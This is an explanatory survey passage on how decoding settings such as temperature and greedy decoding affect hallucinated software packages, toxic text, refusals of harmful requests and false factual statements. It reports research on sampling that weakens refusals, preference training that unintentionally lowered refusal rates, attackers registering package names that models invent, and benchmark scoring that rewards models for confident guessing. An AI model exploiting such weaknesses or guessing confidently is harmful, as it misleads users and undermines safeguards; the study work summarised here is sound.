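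These results conflict less than they seem to. DeepGuard measured security and correctness together in a model trained for security, Lee and colleagues measured compilation and security together in older models, and Flood measured security alone. Flood's measure comes closest to testing whether sharpening makes code more secure, and for the average prompt, sharpening makes hardly any difference. Low temperature may still be the right choice for code because the code works more often.

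### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made software that developers download by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Trying to install it would normally just produce an error message, but anyone can register an unused name. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malicious software under one of them and wait for people to install it.

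*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) measured how often this happens. The study generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript programs with 16 models and checked the recommended packages against the registries. On average, about 5% of the packages commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 22% for open models. These models are now old, so current rates may be quite different. Invented names became more common as the temperature rose, which agrees with the popular expectation that more likely completions are safer.

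An attacker cares less about how many package names a model invents than about whether it repeats the same ones. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% in none. This suggests that some inventions are accidents of sampling, while others are close to the model's default output.

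Lower temperature should affect these two kinds of invention in opposite ways. Suppose that on one prompt a model gives a real package a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over 40 invented names. On another prompt, it gives a single invented name 0.4 and three real packages 0.2 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each name as one token:

| Chance of an invented name | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
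|---|---|---|---|
| 40 invented names, 0.01 each | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| One invented name, 0.4 | 40% | 57% | 100% |

On the first prompt, sharpening removes almost all of the danger, which was already small because an attacker would have to register 40 names to catch everyone. On the second prompt, the attacker needs to register only one. If 1,000 developers send that prompt, about 400 see the attacker's package at T = 1, and all 1,000 see it under greedy decoding. So a lower temperature can reduce the overall rate of invented packages, as Spracklen and colleagues found, while making the most exploitable ones more frequent.

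An installer can catch an invented package by looking up its name in the registry, but only until somebody registers that name. After that, the check has to establish whether the package is trustworthy, and neither the package's existence nor the probability the model assigned to its name can show that.

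## Toxic text and refusals

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a hostile prompt can make hostile text the most probable continuation. Post-training can make a refusal or a polite answer the most probable reply to the same prompt. The effect of decoding on toxic and harmful text therefore depends on both the prompt and the model's training.

### Toxic text from base models

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave the first halves to five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored each completion from 0 to 1 for the probability that it was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The paper counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic.

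For each prompt, they drew 25 completions of up to 20 tokens at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 completions, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 87%. The other four models had broadly similar results.

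Both measures rise with the number of draws, because another draw can raise the highest score but never lower it. Neither therefore shows how often a single completion is toxic. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 draws and 0.65 for 100. If only 2.7% of completions are toxic, the earlier formula for memorised passages gives a 50% chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 draws and a 94% chance in 100.

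A toxicity probability of 50% could also come from a model that always writes toxic text on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Sharpening might remove nearly all toxic text if such text is rare on every prompt, but it would not change this model's toxicity rate.

These measures also favor greedy decoding, because it returns the same completion all 25 times and so has only one chance to produce a toxic one. Suppose 3% of completions are toxic under both greedy decoding and sampling. If the risk is the same on every prompt, the toxicity probability is 3% for greedy decoding but 53% for sampling. Gehman and colleagues used only one sampling setting in their main tests, so their results can't show whether more probable text is less toxic.

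In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison by averaging the toxicity scores of single completions. They varied the temperature, top-k, top-p and number of beams for two base models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL. One set of prompts contained 5,000 story ideas, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and the other contained the 5,000 most toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection.

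On the story ideas, the text was less toxic at lower temperatures, in line with the popular expectation. Raising p in top-p sampling made no difference until p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL. Xu and colleagues infer that the toxic words were mostly among the least probable 10% to 20% at each step, which truncation removes.

On the toxic prompts, the trends reversed. Toxic words were among the most probable, so sharpening made them even more likely, and beam search made the text more toxic still, especially with many beams. The story ideas behaved like prompt A in the earlier example, and the toxic prompts like prompt B. Repetition may explain part of the beam search result, since a toxic phrase that starts to loop can fill much of a 200-token completion.

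The choice of prompts mattered far more than the settings, at least for top-k sampling from GPT-2 Large:

| Average toxicity | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story ideas | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.470 |

Xu and colleagues write that toxicity on the story ideas rises with k, but it doesn't over this range. Small differences in these scores also deserve some caution because, as Gehman and colleagues note, classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. A setting that changes what the model writes about could therefore change the score without changing how offensive the text is. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) reports that fairness in open-ended text also varies significantly with decoding settings, and that the usual settings are not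 the best for fairness.

Xu and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction by using information about toxicity. They trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text. At each step, they limited the original model to its ten most probable tokens and favoured those the toxic copy scored lowest, regardless of how the original model ranked those ten. Average toxicity on the toxic prompts fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

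Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on web text selected for being non-toxic, which lowered its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%. Like post-training, this changed the model's probabilities and left the sampling settings alone.

### How a refusal becomes the probable reply

Few web pages answer a request for dangerous instructions with "I'm sorry", so a base model will usually give that reply a low probability. Developers raise that probability by training the model on examples of refusals, or by rewarding refusals of harmful requests. The remaining probability goes to answers that comply with the request. Once the model has written the first words of a refusal, the rest usually follows.

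Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests in the test set JailbreakBench, and 87 of the 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". In all seven models they tested, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly whether greedy decoding would lead to a refusal, using only the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt.

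If the opening settles the matter, we can treat the choice between refusing and complying as a choice between two tokens. Suppose that on one harmful prompt the model gives the refusal opening a probability of 0.9, and on another, which is closer to the borderline, only 0.4:

| Chance of a refusal | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 100% | 99% | 90% | 75% |
| Borderline case | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
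| Average | 50% | 65% | 65% | 60% |

A higher temperature makes the model less likely to refuse in the clear case and more likely to refuse in the borderline case. The average refusal rate over the two cases hardly changes between T = 0.5 and T = 2, and it is lowest under greedy decoding. On a test set consisting almost entirely of clear cases, greedy decoding would instead appear safest.

Reasoning models complicate this account because they normally write out their reasoning before they refuse or comply. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 70.9% of the requests in the StrongReject test set with reasoning on, and to 3.1% with it off. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so a refusal can be likely when the model has to answer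 immediately but unlikely after it has written out its reasoning.

Their remedy, a training method called PreSafe, teaches the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. With reasoning on, the trained version gave harmful answers to only 3.4% of the same requests, and its scores on mathematics and science questions stayed close to the original model's.

### When preference training misses its target

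Much post-training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as preferred. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained this way give the preferred response a higher sequence probability than the rejected one. Most of the models did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets.

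On one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, the four models in the main comparison ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their sequence probability. When ranking by average log-probability per token instead, the models got 53% to 54% right, barely better than chance.

The reason lies partly in the training objective. A popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce this loss for each pair:

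loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises above its starting value. It can fall a long way before the preferred response becomes the more likely of the two.

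Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that if the rejected response starts with a log-probability higher than the preferred one's by c, the order reverses only when the DPO loss falls to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, a starting gap of 10 requires a loss of 0.31, while a gap of 50 requires 0.007. Long texts can easily differ by that much. In the researchers' experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time it performed best on held-out data.

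This is good evidence against assuming that preferred text is generally more probable after training, but it is weaker evidence about refusals. The pairs mostly come from general-purpose datasets, and both responses in a pair may be far less probable than what the model would write itself. A model could rank such pairs no better than chance and still have a refusal as its most probable reply to a harmful request. Early in DPO training, judges preferred the model's own responses more often as its ranking of the pairs improved, but later the two measures moved in opposite directions.

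A more direct problem for the account of refusals comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train two post-trained models, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. The refusal rate fell instead, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. These figures are for the requests used in training, but the drops were similar on requests held back for testing.

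The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less probable. Suppose a model starts with two refusals at a probability of 0.4 each and a harmful answer at 0.2, and is trained to prefer the first refusal to the second. After training, the first refusal has a probability of 0.1, the second 0.01 and the harmful answer 0.89. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 because the first refusal is now ten times as probable as the second. Greedy decoding, which would have refused before training, now returns the harmful answer.

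The training data in Razin and colleagues' experiment made this likely. The models had written both responses in each pair, and for more than 70% of requests both were refusals. When two responses have similar internal representations, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other too. The same thing happened with one-word answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

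Razin and colleagues could prevent the damage by choosing the training pairs more carefully. They kept the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations in the model. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also raised them, but by less. Their result is best read as a warning about training data, since carefully trained models do make refusals probable, as Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals show. But a developer can't assume that sharpening will favour refusals just because a model had preference training.

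### Refusals at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues also measured what happens to greedy refusals under sampling. They gave seven models 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts and found which ones each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten responses to each prompt at three temperatures, and a panel of three classifiers judged whether each response was a refusal. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the three sets of prompts:

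| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals kept, JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| Greedy refusals kept, XSTest | 99.1% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| Greedy refusals kept, WildJailbreak | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Correct decisions, JailbreakBench | 90.4% | 89.9% | 87.2% |
| Correct decisions, XSTest | 93.7% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Correct decisions, WildJailbreak | 83.8% | 84.3% | 82.4% |

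A decision is correct if the model refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. Up to T = 1.5, temperature had little effect on either measure. At T = 2, well above the usual settings, the seven models kept 91.9% of their greedy refusals on average. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak.

The first measure can only show harm from sampling, because it covers only prompts that greedy decoding refused and so misses new refusals on other prompts. It also counts incoherent responses as lost refusals. The second measure includes changes in both directions, which is probably one reason it falls less. On prompts that greedy decoding had answered harmlessly, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the responses sampled at T = 2 were harmful.

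Models can also refuse in different words when sampling changes their standard opening. On JailbreakBench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its responses at T = 2 departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, yet about 93% were still refusals. The two-token example above therefore overstates the effect of temperature.

All seven models also used truncation. With its default truncation, a top-p of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate text in 70.5% of completions at T = 1.5 and nearly all at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues switched it to a stricter method. They note that earlier studies found that unusual decoding settings can weaken refusals in open models.

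### Changed verdicts and average compliance

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) examined temperatures between 0 and 1, the range in which most systems run. It gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each of the 70,080 responses refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict across the 20 combinations of seed and temperature.

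Higher temperatures made verdicts less stable. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of requests received mixed verdicts at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. The share rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1% to 23.6%, while for Gemma 3 12B it rose from 4.9% to 12.6%.

But full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0%. It averaged about 6% over all four temperatures, by Larsen's verdict totals. Larsen suggests that some responses at T = 1 may have been too incoherent to help with the request, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the models were better at refusing.

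Sampling can make verdicts less stable without making compliance more common. Suppose that under greedy decoding, a model always refuses one harmful request and always complies with another. At T = 1, it complies with the first 10% of the time and with the second 90% of the time. Average compliance is 50% at both settings. But at T = 1, five draws for either request have a 41% chance of including both a refusal and a compliant response, compared with no chance under greedy decoding.

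Some of the instability in Larsen's results comes from the judge, Claude. Among requests whose five greedy responses were identical, Claude gave mixed verdicts on nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B and one of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B. The measured instability also depends on how partial compliance is classified. When Larsen counted it as refusal, the share of requests with mixed verdicts across all configurations fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

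The right answer to the unstable requests was often debatable. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to a request received the same verdict. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. This fits the idea that temperature matters most when neither refusal nor compliance is clearly more likely.

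Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and three levels of numerical precision, collecting about 322,000 responses. Among the more vulnerable models, the rate of changed decisions reached 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average share of harmful requests that succeeded changed only modestly.

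Prasad and Pal included precision because many operators quantize their models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Reducing the weights to four bits left the success rate of harmful requests unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The main exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the outset, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Combining quantization with a higher temperature mostly did no more harm than expected from their separate effects.

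Other studies do find more harmful answers at higher temperatures. In two reasoning models that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained with PreSafe, harmful answers generally became more common as the temperature rose, with a sharp increase above 0.8 on WildJailbreak. Raising p or k had a milder effect. These models had learned to refuse immediately, so they resemble the clear case in the two-token example, where sampling removes more refusals than it adds. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning models without this training respond the same way.

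The effect also differs between model families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7, averaging over five random seeds. The Llama-based models were always more harmful at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) found almost no difference in toxicity between greedy decoding and sampling in two post-trained models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It gave the models about 1,200 highly toxic prompts, with four versions of the surrounding instructions. Greedy decoding produced slightly higher toxicity scores in six of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.03. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect, moving GPT-4's score under greedy decoding from 0.17 to 0.88.

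For models that refuse reliably under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep those refusals while sampling all other responses. Their method begins each response greedily and compares the first few tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. If the text stops matching, the method discards it and samples a new response at the chosen temperature. At T = 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. It gives no protection on prompts where greedy decoding would produce a harmful answer.

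## False statements of fact

A model can state a falsehood for three reasons, and decoding affects each differently. In a slip, the model gives the true answer the highest probability, but sampling draws another one. In a guess, no answer has much probability, so any answer it gives is probably wrong. In a confident error, a false answer has the highest probability.

Three invented questions show what temperature does. In the slip example, the true answer has a probability of 0.8 and four false ones have 0.05 each. In the guess example, one false answer has 0.1, while the true answer and 17 other false ones have 0.05 each. In the confident error example, a false answer has 0.7 and the true one 0.3. If each answer is a single token, these are the chances of getting the true one:

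| Chance of the true answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Guess | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Confident error | 30% | 16% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes slips and makes confident errors more consistent. When the model is guessing, lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 hardly changes how often it is right, but makes the guess look more settled. The most likely false answer appears in 10% of samples at T = 1, in 18% at T = 0.5 and in all of them under greedy decoding. The effect of temperature on average accuracy therefore depends on how many of a test's questions lead to slips, confident errors or guesses.

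### Slips and factual-nucleus sampling

Early evidence on factual errors favoured greedy decoding. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had base models of five sizes continue sentences on subjects with a Wikipedia article. They counted a name or other specific entity in the continuation as an error if it didn't appear in that article. For the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, the error rate was 33.3% under top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and 20.9% under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also produced fewer errors in the four smaller models.

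This measure is rough, because a true statement can mention something the article leaves out, and a false one can combine names that the article contains. It still agreed fairly well with an expert's ratings of 200 continuations (a correlation of −0.77), though the expert was one of the researchers.

Greedy decoding had its usual drawback of repetition, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false yet, but the model's next words, "a Lutheran minister", made the sentence false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the top-p threshold as each sentence goes on:

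pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting threshold, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. By then, a top token with a probability of 0.3 or more excludes all the others, so decoding is often greedy in practice. A full stop resets the threshold to 0.9. These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

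| Decoding | Entity errors | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Top-p (p = 0.9) | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% |

With the lower floor, the method removed most of the extra errors that top-p sampling adds, while producing much less repetition than greedy decoding. At the same level of repetition, it also made fewer errors than top-p sampling with a lower fixed threshold. *REAL Sampling* (2024), which proposes a later method, notes that the test's code checks only the first sentence of each continuation. Checking three sentences gave a similar overall trend.

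Errors that remain under greedy decoding can't come from random sampling. The 530-billion-parameter model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman. Nicholas Sparks, whose books are similar to hers, wrote it. The prompt can also make a false statement likely. After the false statement that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, greedy decoding produced "Cancer can be prevented by eating too much red meat", followed by the same claim about sugar and fat.

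Further training reduced errors more than the choice of sampler did. Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model on Wikipedia sentences with the article's title in front, so that a sentence about "he" also named the person. They trained it to predict only the second half of each sentence. With factual-nucleus sampling, entity errors fell from 42.1% to 23.6% after this training.

### Temperature and accuracy in newer models

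In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tested five post-trained models at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, asking each question ten times per temperature. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of it. But they asked each model only questions it had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. The test therefore couldn't show whether a higher temperature sometimes produces the right answer to a question that greedy decoding gets wrong.

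Effects are much smaller in tests that include all questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 questions about rarely documented knowledge. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 69.7% of factual reading questions correctly at T = 0, 69.4% at T = 0.5 and 68.8% at T = 1. These differences are well within the margin of error.

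Temperature affects some models more than others. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored answers at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that most models' scores moved by no more than 0.02, but the score of Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

Slips may be rare in newer models at T = 1, since post-training often concentrates probability on one answer, as the discussion of calibration explained. Alternatively, higher temperature may add slips on some questions and correct confident errors on others, leaving the average nearly unchanged. Average accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations.

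Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test, with 35 open models at four temperatures. A program generated documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. Some questions were about things the documents never mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Across 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 and the lowest fabrication rate in 42.

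Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but this compares T = 0 with three higher settings combined. T = 0 came out best in 42 of the 90 combinations, which favours it, since it would come out best in only about 22 if temperature made no difference. The differences in overall accuracy were also small. At the shortest text length, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, compared with 72 between the best and worst models. With longer texts, T = 0 caused many more endless loops, up to 48 times as many as T = 1.

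Llama 3.1 70B shows why temperature can't do much about fabrication. It correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document, but it fabricated answers to 53% of questions about things the documents never mention. The best temperature for avoiding fabrication lowered that rate only to 49.5%, so these errors are not mainly accidents of random sampling.

### Guesses and semantic entropy

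In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. A user who saw these different answers would at least have a reason to distrust them. Greedy decoding would have returned the same date each time, so asking again would have seemed to confirm it.

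Agreement among a model's repeated answers can rise without any gain in accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) sampled a model's answers to forecasting questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. About 37% were correct at every temperature up to roughly 1.6, but agreement fell steadily from 66% at 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. The model's stated confidence stayed near 50% up to 1.6, even as agreement fell.

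Semantic entropy turns disagreement among samples into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. They sample ten answers to the same question at T = 1, with some truncation.
2. They use another language model to judge whether each of two answers implies the other. If so, the two answers go into the same group.
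3. They estimate the probability p of each group and add up −p × ln p over all groups.

In the simplest version, p is just the group's share of the ten answers. Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 1932 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1934 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1929 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 1.28. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of "the capital of France is Paris" would count as ten different answers and give 2.30 instead of 0.

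Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of model and task. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy over wordings, and chance would give 50%. A system could use semantic entropy to decline questions when its answers vary widely in meaning.

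The method can group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998, it put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues also say that it does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make false answers easier to detect. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions produced answers that all meant the same thing, but detection did not consistently improve. Some of the added variety was unrelated to whether the answer was false.

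### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that training predictably leads models to guess. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Their theory implies that a base model's rate of false statements about such facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

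This bound applies to the total probability of false statements, which is the error rate under ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding could have a lower error rate. If a base model gives "I don't know" a probability of only 5% and divides the rest evenly over all 365 dates, "I don't know" can still be the most probable reply, like the stock refusal in the earlier example.

According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training often discourages models from admitting uncertainty because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who train for high scores will encourage guessing.

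If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and admitting ignorance would be the better choice. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of ignorance, since adding a few specialised tests would leave the incentive to guess in place. Changing the temperature does not remove that incentive either. If training has made "I don't know" less probable than a specific date, sharpening may make it less probable still.

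### Popular misconceptions and other confident errors

Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure falsehoods that models pick up from people. Its 817 questions cover subjects that many people have misconceptions about, so the false answers may well be common in the training text. Lee and colleagues report that larger base models generally did worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones, although larger models made fewer errors on the researchers' own test of names and facts. They suggest that the two tests measure different kinds of knowledge. Another possible reason is that larger models imitate their training text more closely, including its misconceptions.

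Misconceptions were still a problem for small models released in 2024. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five of them under greedy decoding, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share of truthful answers ranged from 42% for Llama 3.1 8B to 64% for GLM-4 9B. These figures can overstate how often a model gives a correct answer, because TruthfulQA counts an empty reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful. High scores from newer models may also be inflated, since Roig notes evidence that the test's questions have leaked into training data.

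A confident error doesn't always come from a widespread misconception or a missing fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under greedy decoding and in five samples at temperature 0.5. They then put the same questions in different settings, such as a child asking for help with a school project or two students preparing for a test. Some of the greedy answers were now wrong.

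The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the certainty threshold. About a fifth of the errors from Mistral-7B-Instruct had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. Lowering the temperature would make such an error almost certain to recur.

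Among the questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong with high certainty in either setting, 27% were wrong with high certainty in both, when certainty was measured by probability. Random sets of errors of the same size would have overlapped by only 4%, so these errors were not just noise. But the study deliberately looked for prompts that cause errors, so its percentages don't show how often confident errors occur in ordinary use.

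### Contrasting a model's layers

Temperature never changes how the possible next tokens rank by probability, so it can't move the true answer above a more probable false one. Contrastive decoding can change that ranking because it compares two sets of probabilities. Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that compare the outputs of two models or prompts from methods that compare layers of the same model, such as DoLa (Chuang and colleagues, 2023).

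A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the final layer's output determines the next-token probabilities. DoLa also computes probabilities from an earlier layer, on the theory that later layers contribute more factual knowledge while earlier ones reflect superficial patterns. It gives each candidate token v the score

score(v) = log q_final(v) − log q_early(v)

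and applies the softmax to these scores. Only tokens whose final probability is at least a fraction a of the highest one can compete.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. The earlier layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.1, and the final layer gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of "Canberra" quadruples while that of "Sydney" stays the same, so DoLa gives "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. Without the cutoff, a wildly wrong token that rose from 0.001 to 0.02 would have scored higher than both. With a = 0.1, the cutoff excludes that token because its final probability is below 0.05.

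The same calculation can make the model get an easy token wrong. Suppose the model only has to copy a number from the question, and both layers give the right number a probability of 0.9. A wrong number rises from 0.05 in the earlier layer to 0.1 in the later one, which is enough to pass the cutoff. Because its probability doubled while the right number's stayed the same, it ends up twice as probable as the right number. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that DoLa contrasts layers at every token, including simple ones that don't need it.

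Their active variant, ActLCD, trains a small additional program to decide at each token whether to contrast the layers or decode greedily. The program learns by reinforcement learning from texts in which every token has a label for the better choice. Missing a needed contrast costs 5 points and making an unnecessary one costs 1. These are the shares of truthful answers on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | ActLCD |
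|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 46.8% | 52.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.3% | 59.2% | 68.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.4% | 66.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.1% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.0% | 53.9% | 60.5% |

DoLa helped four of the models and hurt GLM-4. On school mathematics problems, DoLa lowered accuracy for four of the five models, by up to 4 percentage points, while ActLCD raised accuracy for all five. ActLCD also reduced the number of invented software packages. It did less well on long answers, where it slightly raised the share of statements that were true but led two of the models to make fewer true statements. ActLCD took between 7% and 62% more time per token than greedy decoding, depending on the model.

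Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that contrasted layers only where the model's confidence was high. The rule did worse than greedy decoding for four of the five models on StrategyQA, a test that requires combining several facts. Confidence alone was a poor guide to where the token ranking needed correcting.

### Telling the errors apart by sampling

A user can investigate a doubtful answer by asking the same question about ten times in separate conversations, at a temperature near 1. If nearly all the new answers agree on a different answer, the original was probably a slip. If they differ from one another, the model is guessing. If they repeat the original, the user still can't tell whether it is true or a confident error.

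In the invented questions from the start of this discussion, over many samples, the model gives the true answer 80% of the time in the slip example and the false one 70% of the time in the confident error example. Semantic entropy, calculated from the full probabilities, is 2.93 for the guess, 0.78 for the slip and 0.61 for the confident error. It clearly separates the guess from the other two, but it ranks the confident error, whose most likely answer is false, as the most certain of the three.

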